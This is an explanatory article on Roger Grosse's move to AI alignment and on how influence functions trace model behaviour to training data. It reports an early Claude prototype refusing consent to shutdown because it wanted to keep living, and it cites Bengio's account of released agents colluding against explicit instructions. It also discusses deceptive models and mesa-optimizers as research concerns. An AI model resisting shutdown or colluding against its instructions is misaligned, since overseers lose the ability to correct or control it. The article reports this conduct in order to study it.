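# Roger Grosse on influence functions and his reasons for working on alignment

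## Who Roger Grosse is and why he turned to alignment

Roger Grosse is a computer scientist who spent about a decade studying how neural networks train before moving to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend and value. His main work in alignment is training data attribution, which means working out which training examples are responsible for a given behaviour of a model. As of 30 August 2026, his homepage listed him as an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a member of the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that builds the Claude language models.

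He studied symbolic systems and computer science at Stanford and took his doctorate at MIT in 2014. His advisers were Bill Freeman and Josh Tenenbaum, according to the Vector Institute's faculty profile, *Roger Grosse*. He came to Toronto as a postdoc, joined the faculty, and was a founding member of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in the city. He moved to Anthropic during a sabbatical, most likely in 2023. The undated page for the University of Toronto's *What Now?*, a podcast on which he was a guest, describes the move as "last year".

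### What training a network involves

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, and those numbers are its parameters. A large language model has billions. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data with the parameters it has now. For a language model the data is text, and the loss on a passage is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. The gradient records, for every parameter at once, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training repeats one small step a great many times:

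$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the step size. Each step changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

Developers train language models in stages. Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, uses general text and produces a model that can continue almost any document. The later stages, called fine-tuning, shape that model into an assistant. Because no one writes the model's answers by hand at any stage, the explanation for surprising behavior lies somewhere in the data and the many training steps, rather than in a line of code. Grosse's earlier expertise is relevant to finding that explanation.

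### The earlier research

Grosse first studied how a machine can find structure in unlabelled data. As a student he worked on intrinsic images, splitting a photograph into the colour of the surfaces and the light falling on them. He also co-wrote a 2009 paper on convolutional deep belief networks, which learn a hierarchy of visual features from unlabelled pictures. For his doctorate he wrote a program that automated part of a statistician's job, choosing a model for the data. It built larger models out of simple ones, such as sorting the data into clusters or summarising it along a few dimensions, and searched for the combination that fitted best. A 2015 paper on importance weighted autoencoders continued this line of work. It gave generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling the old, a more accurate training target. *Roger Grosse*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian organisation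 that funds his research chair, lists the 2009 and 2015 papers among his relevant publications.

At Toronto, Grosse turned to how neural networks are trained. To speed up training, he and James Martens developed K-FAC, a second-order method. The gradient gives only the slope of the loss, while a second-order method also uses the curvature (how the slope changes from place to place), so it can take long steps where the slope changes little and short ones where it changes sharply. The exact curvature of a large network is far too big to store, so K-FAC uses a compact approximation. Grosse also worked on reversible networks, which need less memory to train because their layers can run backwards, allowing the computer to recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. He also studied how to tune hyperparameters (settings such as step size that gradient descent does not adjust by itself),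 how to measure how uncertain a network ought to be about its predictions, and how to prune a network by removing parameters it can do without.

Several of these problems involve predicting the effect of a change to a model or its training. To tune a hyperparameter, one can estimate how the trained parameters would shift if the setting changed slightly. To prune, one estimates how much the loss would rise if a given parameter were set to zero. Training data attribution estimates how the trained parameters would shift if one example counted for slightly more. All three estimates depend on curvature, which Grosse already knew how to approximate efficiently. In 2022, probably before he moved to Anthropic, he and his students published a paper on influence functions, which he later applied to language models.

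His teaching later shifted in the same direction. According to the University of Toronto's list of his *Past Courses*, he taught a graduate course on models of uncertainty in 2017, one on the dynamics of neural network training in 2021 and 2022, and one on AI alignment in winter 2024.

### His reasons, and when he gave them

Grosse has explained his move to alignment briefly, in a two-sentence statement, a magazine interview, the introduction to a course, and a paragraph on his homepage. Each was for a different audience, and the reader has to infer some of the reasoning that connects them.

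The earliest is in *Roger Grosse*, his entry among the researchers linked to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The entry has no date, but the institute filed his portrait under September 2021, so the text is probably from about then. Asked why he cared about existential safety, he wrote that people have built dangerous technologies before, but never one that deliberately pursued long-term goals that might conflict with ours. He thought machines smarter than people were likely "in the next few decades". If they come, he wrote, the only hope for a good outcome is to prepare well in advance.

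That argument does not explain why the machines, if they do arrive on Grosse's schedule, would have goals of their own, or why those goals would conflict with anyone's. A fuller answer appears in a 2024 *University of Toronto Magazine* article based on interviews with him and his colleague Sheila McIlraith. Grosse says only that an AI system can behave "as if it had a goal", even though nobody programmed one in. McIlraith gives an example she credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot told to fetch coffee will acquire further goals on the way, such as getting to the front of the line quickly, and it may hurt the people standing there because nobody told it not to. The example shows how a harmless instruction can lead to harmful sub-goals, but it does not show that a language model has any stable goal to begin with. Grosse has treated that as an open question. He told his students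 in 2024 that it was unclear how well the notion of alignment fits language models, and that finding out was part of the job.

In the same article, Grosse said he had followed the debate about AI risk for a long time and had "sort of bought into the arguments" that very powerful systems would probably end badly for us, but he "thought that was far away." Models' ability to reason changed his mind about the timing. In 2019, he said, he would have agreed that deep learning could do many amazing things but denied that it could reason. By 2024 he thought it sensible to say that a model reasons when it works through a problem step by step, as a person would.

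It would be easy to read this as a conversion after ChatGPT, and the dates don't quite fit that. In the Future of Life Institute entry, probably a year or more before ChatGPT came out, he already planned to give safety as large a share of his work as he could without letting the standard of that work slip. He also listed four directions for his group:

- games between two networks, a prover and a verifier, that reward answers which are easy to check;
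- the conditions under which a mesa-optimizer arises, that is, a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, possibly a different one from the objective it was trained on;
- better tools for understanding networks;
- scaling laws, which relate a network's performance to its size, data and computing power, and which feed into forecasts.

Training data attribution is not on the list by name, though it would fit under the third item. Grosse seems to have turned to alignment in two stages. He first accepted the argument and gave it a share of his research, with a time horizon of decades. Then that horizon shortened and alignment became his main focus. By August 2026 his homepage listed attribution first among four research directions, and he wrote there that, given how fast AI is progressing, robust alignment "seems like the most important thing we can be working on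 now".

The second stage depends on a forecast, and people close to the technology have since reported the same acceleration. For instance, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that within four years AI had gone from first seeming to understand language to "making frontier math breakthroughs". The comment is in a public copy of an open letter's signatures that akrolsmir (2026) posted to GitHub in *Pacing the Frontier*.

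### The 2024 course

He made his case most fully in the alignment course, starting with the harms that people already associate with AI. Analysing the data of millions of consumers puts their privacy at risk, a system that makes decisions about people can be unfair to them, and software that writes convincing text can write convincing falsehoods. Each of these harms comes directly from the system's intended use, so one can find it by examining that use.

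Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined for the course as a single system able to act competently across a broad range of domains, breaks that connection in two ways. First, a general system may turn out to be capable in areas its developers never considered and would not think to test. His examples were biotechnology, cyberwarfare and a system's ability to copy itself. Second, systems built within the next few years might plausibly pursue goals without a person overseeing each step. Together, generality and autonomy enormously increase the number of things that can go wrong. Developers can no longer tell from the intended use where to look for problems, so they have to ask what the system can do and what it is disposed to do.

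A similar premise underlies the senior fellowship he received in 2024 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The project description in Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse* is blunter than anything in the 2021 statement: AGI systems "will learn potentially catastrophic capabilities". This prediction leaves open what the systems would do with those capabilities.

Roughly the first half of the course used idealized agents to study the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet. One was the optimal planner, which always picks the actions with the best expected result by its own measure. Another was universal induction, a theoretical predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours the simple ones. Nobody can build either, but one can prove things about them. The robot in the coffee line is a simple example of an optimal planner. However clever it is, it ignores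 the other customers because they do not appear in its objective. One can then vary the assumptions and check whether that conclusion still holds. Grosse told his students that future systems would differ from these models in crucial ways.

The second half turned to methods for existing language models. It covered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. It also covered scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that are hard for people to judge), how to keep a model harmless under deliberate attack, and how to combine the values of many people. To his knowledge, the course was only the fifth time a major university had taught alignment as a regular course. Much of the material had never been taught in a course before, and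 he thanked the students for being the first to try it.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement for experts and public figures to sign. The whole statement was one sentence, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) confirms. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Grosse signed it, and the center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists him among the AI scientists, as an associate professor at "University of Toronto and Anthropic", next to several Toronto colleagues.

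A signer only has to agree that the risk of extinction is real enough to deserve effort worldwide, and that it belongs alongside two other dangers that governments already spend money on. The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and it proposes no policy, such as a pause or a licensing scheme. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it while running companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time. Grosse's signature is therefore good evidence that he publicly took the risk seriously by 2023, but weak evidence of any more specific view.

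### Do present harms deserve the attention instead?

One complaint about the statement, and about research like Grosse's, is that they direct limited attention to machines nobody has built, when AI is already hurting people through biased decisions, surveillance and disinformation.

Grosse agrees with the first half, and in the course he called the present harms serious and worthy of both research and activism. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly argued in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* for confronting immediate and future risks together. He pointed out that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19.

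If the course's distinction is right and the new risks arise outside the intended use, people who study the intended use will not come across them, and somebody else has to look. That justifies having a field of alignment research, but it doesn't establish how large the field should be compared with work on bias or privacy, and Grosse has not offered a figure. Alignment research also overlaps with that work in practice, since tracing a prejudiced answer to its sources in the training data takes the same calculation as tracing a threatening one.

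The objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because harms of the kind Grosse's course anticipated are no longer hypothetical. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, describes AI agents already released that collude with one another against explicit instructions and do things that would be crimes if a person did them.

### Should a safety researcher work at a frontier company?

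Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published that essay on 8 October 2026 as a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Like Grosse, he had thought of catastrophic risk as a remote problem. ChatGPT convinced him that the field was much further along than he had assumed, but he drew a different conclusion than Grosse did about where to work.

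He argues that safety teams inside the companies are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company or country must get there before a less scrupulous rival, because he reads the evidence as showing that none of them is ready to build such systems safely. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who told *Time* that colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and settled for making their own part of it safe. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September over the danger of human extinction. Bengio offers LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal, as an example of somewhere else to go. The governments of Canada and Germany have newly committed more than $200 million to it.

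He has an obvious interest in recruiting, but he is fair to the other side. He writes that there are "real reasons to continue" at a company, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. That access matters a lot for Grosse's kind of work, because tracing a model's behaviour to its training data requires both the parameters and the data, and companies rarely publish the data behind their best models. Outside researchers can develop the method on open models, but they can't run it on a frontier model whose owner keeps its parameters and training data private.

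However, knowing which data produces which behaviour is useful for building better products as well as safer ones. The disagreement is therefore about whether the safety gained inside a company outweighs the help it gives to the race, and nobody has a good way of measuring either. Grosse seems aware of the problem. On the Toronto podcast he called working on AI systems while investigating their safety a "difficult needle to thread". He said that as capabilities rise, it also becomes necessary to keep the models secure from bad actors and to make sure that they "won't intentionally carry out harmful plans". He was speaking around two years before Bengio's letter, so he was not replying to it, and he did not say what would persuade him that the attempt had failed. He has kept his university post throughout, so he has a job to return to.

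The pressure on people in his position has grown since then. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the Center for AI Safety led a statement on the company's risk-taking that has gathered more than 1,000 signatures, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Grosse signed the same organisation's one-sentence statement in 2023.

Some employees have taken a middle course, staying in their jobs while asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. Workers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies made this request in "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported on it for *Fortune* the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It is unclear whether Grosse signed. The copy that akrolsmir made on the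 day of publication lists 867 names, including Amodei and many of Anthropic's alignment researchers, but not Grosse. However, another 267 people had signed anonymously, and the total had reached 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August.

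## What an influence function measures and how it is computed

An influence function estimates what one document contributed to a language model, using a model that has already been trained. Measuring the contribution directly would require leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model with and without the document and comparing the results. For a large model, this would cost millions of dollars per document. Statisticians devised influence functions in the 1970s for much smaller models, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

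### The formula

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from the average loss over $N$ training examples and add one more example, $z$, with an adjustable weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single example, and $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$ is the parameters that minimize the whole expression. At $\epsilon = 0$ the extra example has no weight, and $\theta^\star(0)$, or just $\theta^\star$, is the model as trained. At $\epsilon = 1/N$ the extra example has the same weight as any other. If $z$ is already in the training data, $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes it.

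The influence of $z$ is the speed at which the optimum moves as $\epsilon$ leaves zero. At a minimum the gradient is zero, whatever the value of $\epsilon$. Writing $L$ for the average loss over the original data,

$$\nabla L(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero leaves $H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z,\theta^\star) = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Therefore

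$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^\star).$$

The parameters would move along the negative gradient to fit $z$ better. The inverse Hessian adjusts that move for the rest of the data. The parameters barely shift in directions where the loss on the existing examples curves sharply, because even a small move would raise that loss a lot, but they shift a long way in directions where it is nearly flat.

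Researchers usually care about what the model does rather than about its parameters. Let $f(\theta)$ be any number computed from the model. For a language model it is typically the log-probability of a chosen completion, say a threatening reply to a particular message. The chain rule gives

$$f(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) - f(\theta^\star) \approx -\epsilon\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^\star).$$

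A predicted change of 0.01 means that the extra example would make the completion about one percent more likely. One can multiply $\nabla f$ by $H^{-1}$ once per query and then take the dot product of the result with each candidate document's gradient, instead of multiplying by $H^{-1}$ for every document.

### A worked example

Fitting a single parameter $\theta$ to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, averaged over the three, gives their mean, $\theta = 3$. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so $H = 1$. For a new number, 7, the gradient of the loss at $\theta = 3$ is $3 - 7 = -4$, so its influence is 4. With $\epsilon = 1/3$, the formula predicts a shift of 4/3, to about 4.33. Refitting on all four numbers gives 4.

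The difference is linearization error, which arises because the formula follows a straight line while the true shift follows a curve as $\epsilon$ grows. The exact shift is $4\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, because the new example adds some curvature, and the formula keeps only $4\epsilon$. With 3,000 numbers averaging 3 instead of three, $\epsilon$ would be 1/3,000 and the two shifts would differ by about 0.03%. The formula also predicts equal and opposite shifts for adding and removing an example. A second copy of the 6 raises the mean by 0.75, and deleting the 6 lowers it by 1.5, but the formula predicts a change of 1 in both cases.

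The chain rule adds a second linear approximation, this time of $f$ as a function of $\theta$. Suppose $f$ is the squared-error loss on a new number, 5, and equals 2 at $\theta = 3$. The formula predicts that adding the 7 will change the loss by $-2.67$, to $-0.67$, but a squared error can't be negative. The actual loss after refitting is 0.5. The method is therefore reliable only for small changes, but adding one document to billions is a very small change.

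### Why neural networks break the derivation

The derivation assumes that there is one best setting of the parameters and that training reaches it. Neither assumption holds for a modern neural network. It usually has so many parameters that many settings fit the data equally well. The loss is then flat in some directions, and $H$ has no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or to avoid overfitting. At such a point the curvature can be negative in some directions, and it is unclear what the formula means.

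In 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates for deep networks with actual retraining, found a poor match, and called the estimates "fragile". Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, a paper on which Grosse was the senior author, asked where the mismatch comes from. They split it into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap. Leave-one-out retraining starts over from the initial parameters, while the formula describes a small move away from the trained ones.
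2. The proximity gap. To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a small constant $\lambda$, the damping, to its diagonal. This is equivalent to penalising any move away from the current parameters.
3. The non-convergence gap. If training stopped early, much of the change that retraining produces is simply the effect of training for longer.
4. Linearization error, as in 4.33 against 4.
5. Solver error, because for a network of any size one can only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

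To measure the parts, Bae and colleagues trained a range of models, deleted one random training example, retrained, and repeated this 20 times for each model. They then compared the outputs on the training data. All five parts were small for logistic regression, which they trained to its single optimum. For neural networks, the first three parts dominated, and in most of the networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. In a small transformer language model, non-convergence contributed the most.

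### The proximal Bregman response function

The first three parts are differences between two well-defined quantities rather than mistakes in a calculation. That led Bae and colleagues to write down the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With the sign set for adding an example, it is

$$\theta^s(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

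Here $\theta^s$ is the network as training left it, converged or not, and $h(\theta,x_i)$ is its output on input $x_i$. The first term keeps the outputs on the training data close to what they are now. The second introduces the new example, and the third keeps the parameters close to their current values. $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, a measure of distance built from the loss:

$$D_i(y,y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y-y^s).$$

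This is the amount by which the loss at $y$ exceeds its linear approximation around $y^s$. It is zero when the two outputs are equal, and for the squared loss above it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-y^s)^2$.

The three-number example shows the purpose of the change. Suppose training had stopped early, at $\theta = 2$. Fitting all four numbers would move $\theta$ to 4, but half of that move would have happened without the 7. Minimising the proximal Bregman objective with no damping moves $\theta$ only to 3.25, a move of 1.25, which is close to the move of 1 that the 7 causes in the fully trained model.

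The slope of the PBRF at $\epsilon = 0$ is $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla \ell(z,\theta^s)$, the classical formula with $G + \lambda I$ in place of $H$. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the curvature computed by treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. For the usual losses, $G$ has no negative curvature, so $G + \lambda I$ is invertible for any positive $\lambda$. Researchers were already using this substitute for practical reasons, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that it gives the exact influence for a different object, the PBRF. Only the slope is exact, so estimates for a finite change still have linearization error.

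Using a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared the predicted changes in test loss with those measured by retraining from the start, by retraining from the trained parameters, and by minimising the PBRF objective. The entries are Pearson correlations between the predicted and measured changes.

| Network | Retrained from the start | Retrained from trained parameters | PBRF |
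|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the individual numbers are noisy, but the last column differs from the other two by too much for noise to explain. Rank correlations with the PBRF were somewhat lower, with LeNet at 0.52. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and still presents the PBRF as a classical remedy.

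### Is the PBRF the right target for safety research?

Explaining a particular model arguably does not require the result of retraining from scratch, since retraining would produce a different network. A researcher who finds a deployed model making threats wants to know which training documents influenced that model's behaviour. Bae and colleagues add that the usual applications, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not depend on an exact retraining result.

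A developer deciding what to filter out of the next model's training data does need the retraining result, and here the PBRF could mislead. It allows only a small adjustment to the finished network, which can't undo a document's effect if the document set off an early development that thousands of later training steps built on. Grosse and colleagues accept this limitation and expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits and large changes in how a model represents information. They checked their estimates against the PBRF, but left open how well the PBRF captures what they ultimately want to understand. Filtering also removes many documents at once, and in the 2022 experiments linearization error rose sharply as more examples were removed.

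The change of target is also convenient, because the three largest sources of disagreement no longer count as error once the PBRF is the standard. A high correlation with the PBRF shows that the calculation is accurate, but whether the PBRF is a useful quantity has to be argued separately. The case for ignoring non-convergence is strong, since anyone studying a single document wants to exclude the effect of extra training. The case for ignoring the warm-start gap is weaker, because a safety researcher may well want to know whether another training run would have produced the same behaviour.

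### Making the curvature affordable

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it down by using an iterative method, but this method can take thousands of steps per query, and each step requires at least as much computation as a gradient.

The alternative was K-FAC, whose compact form Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, derived from the way a network layer works. A layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by a matrix of weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, then the gradient with respect to the weights consists of every entry of $g$ times every entry of $a$. The layer's block of the curvature matrix is therefore an average of products, and K-FAC replaces it with a product of averages:

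$$G_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big] = A \otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. The version of K-FAC used for influence functions also ignores interactions between layers.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has $4{,}096^2 \approx 16.8$ million weights, leaving out bias terms, so its full curvature block has $16.8\text{ million}^2 \approx 281$ trillion entries. At four bytes each, these take up more than a petabyte. $A$ and $S$ are both 4,096 by 4,096 and together have 33.6 million entries, about 8.4 million times fewer, which fit in 134 megabytes. Inversion also takes much less computation, because $(A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$.

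An average of products generally differs from the product of the averages. Martens and Grosse called treating the two as equal "a major approximation" that is unlikely to become exact under any realistic assumptions, but it captured the coarse structure of the curvature in a small test network.

EK-FAC, which Thomas George and colleagues introduced in 2018, corrects part of the error. Any curvature matrix has a set of perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors) and an amount of curvature along each (its eigenvalues). K-FAC restricts the 16.8 million eigenvalues of the example layer to products of 8,192 numbers. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions, which may still be wrong, but uses the gradients to measure the curvature along each one separately. This adds 16.8 million numbers, for a total of about 50 million, or three times the number of weights. Damping is simple in this form because it only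 requires adding $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. Juhan Bae, the first author of the 2022 paper, wrote Kronfluence, an open-source package that computes influence functions with K-FAC or EK-FAC.

### Better inverse-Hessian products

EK-FAC's error comes from its assumptions, so extra computing power does not make it more accurate. The iterative method converges on the right answer but takes too long. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues including Grosse, Bae and McIlraith, combines the two in an algorithm named ASTRA. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it with iterations guided by EK-FAC's curvature estimate, so a few hundred iterations are enough.

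They tested ASTRA against retraining, using the linear datamodelling score. To compute it, they trained models on many random halves of the data, predicted the outcome for each half by adding up the influence scores of its examples, and took the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes. A score of 1 means the predictions put the outcomes in the right order. For the language model GPT-2, this meant fine-tuning 1,000 models. ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several training runs. For a convolutional image network, its averaged score was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. These scores are good enough to rank groups of training examples usefully, but fall well short of predicting what retraining would do.

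*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) drops the Hessian altogether. It criticises approximations such as K-FAC for introducing "structural biases" and instead samples parameter settings around the trained model. The method is as accurate as the best classical influence functions.

### The cost of the training gradients

Even if the inverse Hessian were already known, computing influence would still require the gradient of every candidate document, and for a whole pre-training corpus that takes about as much compute as pre-training did. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), which Grosse co-authored, addressed this problem. Its stated aim was to find a way to credit and pay the people who supply training data, which requires scoring documents routinely rather than for a few interesting outputs. Its method, LoGRA, compresses each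 gradient to a few thousand numbers per layer and stores it on disk, so a new query needs only a search through the saved vectors.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a billion tokens of text, they estimated that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours to score the data against 256 queries. LoGRA processed about 6,500 times as many query-document pairs per second when running 256 queries at once, and about 130 times as many with four at a time, but it needed 3.5 terabytes of storage. In tests on small models, it was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC. *LoRIF* (2026) still describes storing or recomputing the gradients as a separate bottleneck for repeated queries over large datasets.

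Choe and colleagues suggest that the high-curvature directions matter most, and one version of LoGRA keeps only those when compressing gradients. But Wang and colleagues found that discarding the low-curvature directions made the estimates markedly worse. The large Llama experiment used a random projection, so it does not settle whether those directions can be safely discarded.

### Following the training run

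Influence functions use only the finished model, so they cannot account for when an example appeared in training. This is a serious defect for studying an AI assistant, which is pre-trained and then fine-tuned in several rounds. Unrolled differentiation accounts for timing by tracing an example's effect through every later training step, but it requires storing the parameters at each of those steps. As of 2024, the largest network anyone had applied the exact method to had 300,000 parameters.

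Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, with Grosse as senior author, proposed a compromise named SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the undamped influence function multiplies the gradient by $1/\sigma$. SOURCE, for a single segment of $K$ steps of size $\eta$, multiplies it by

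$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

This factor is almost exactly $1/\sigma$ where the curvature is high, but levels off at $\eta K$ where the curvature is low, because training did not last long enough to move the parameters further. The curve looks much like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, so the damping constant $\lambda$ represents the limited length of training.

SOURCE had the highest linear datamodelling scores on every task when each method worked from a single training run. Its lead was clearest for networks that had trained only briefly or on two datasets in turn. With six saved checkpoints, it takes six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions, though one variant takes only three times as much. The largest model in the experiments had 120 million parameters, so the results are little evidence of how SOURCE would perform on a frontier assistant.

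### Randomness between training runs

Two training runs on the same data produce different networks because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, including Grosse as a senior author, therefore ask how removing an example changes the whole distribution of networks that training might produce. In a one-dimensional regression, for example, removing one data point barely changed the mean prediction but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

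They also proved that unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function as training continues, except for a component along directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes that training settles into a local minimum fast enough, but not that there is a single optimum. In a small regression network, the correlation between unrolled differentiation and the influence function reached about 90% late in training.

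In 2022 Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions match leave-one-out retraining poorly because they approximate a different quantity. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy": deleting one example changes the distribution so slightly that random variation between runs hides the effect. Both explanations could be true, and more retraining would help to separate them. If noise is the main cause, averaging over enough runs should make the estimates match the outcomes, whereas a real warm-start gap would remain. In small experiments by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, common attribution methods approximated the leave-one-out distribution well. Repeating the test on a large language model would take many full training runs for each document.

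## What the method found in large language models

A language model's answer is weak evidence of why the model gave it. The same sentence could come from copying a passage, imitating a type of character or working out a plan, and a deceptive model might give answers that look harmless. A full account of the network's internal computations would settle the question, but nobody has one for a large model. In a December 2023 talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse proposed an intermediate approach, which is to find the training examples that made the answer more likely and then work out what the model learned from them.

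Grosse's opening example came from an early prototype of Claude. A user told it that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The prototype refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning and wanted to continue for as long as possible. Grosse did not think this model could prevent a shutdown. But a model's text feeds into its later reasoning, so a wish stated early on could affect what the model does once it can act.

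The prototype may have been imitating stories about machines that want to live. Alternatively, training may have given it something like a survival drive, so that it resists shutdown because being off would keep it from reaching its goals. If it was imitating, the most influential documents should be stories and essays about wanting to survive. If it was planning, they should be documents about complicated plans, and it should also resist shutdown in situations unlike any familiar story. A drive that came from fine-tuning would be harder to detect, because its source would not be in the pre-training data.

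### Searching ten million passages

Grosse and colleagues ran the search in 2023 on four of Anthropic's research models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Even the largest was far smaller than the best models of the time. All four had only been pre-trained, but many of the replies they studied came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The scores therefore help explain how pre-training made a reply possible, not why the assistant preferred it to another.

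EK-FAC had made the curvature practical to approximate, but Grosse's team still had to compute a separate gradient for every candidate document. To shorten the list, they first tried TF-IDF, a search-engine formula that ranks documents by the uncommon words they share with a query, and kept the top 10,000. This biased the results toward documents that shared words with the query. A story about a man dying of thirst shares few words with a chatbot's refusal to be switched off, so it would probably not make the shortlist, even if it had strongly influenced the refusal.

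In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) later measured how far the two kinds of ranking differ. They ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 queries to OLMo2-1B, an open model, once by EK-FAC influence and once by BM25, a keyword formula closely related to TF-IDF. On average, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents. A shortlist of the top 1,000 documents by keywords would have missed 72% of the 100 most influential ones.

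Grosse and colleagues used the keyword results as a benchmark. They estimated how many unfiltered passages they would have to scan to find ten as influential as the top ten from the shortlist. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries, and they scanned at least 10 million. Each passage was 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

They could do this because a document's gradient is the same for every query, so many queries can share one pass through the data. But each query also needs a gradient as large as the model, and storing many of these takes a lot of memory. So they compressed each layer's part of the query gradient to rank 32, storing it as the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The influence scores hardly changed, and about 50 queries could then share a pass.

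### How influence spreads over the data

Grosse said in the talk that he had not known whether a few documents would dominate, which would suggest memorisation, or whether every document would contribute a tiny amount. The result was in between. The upper tail of the influence scores followed a power law, so very high scores were rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

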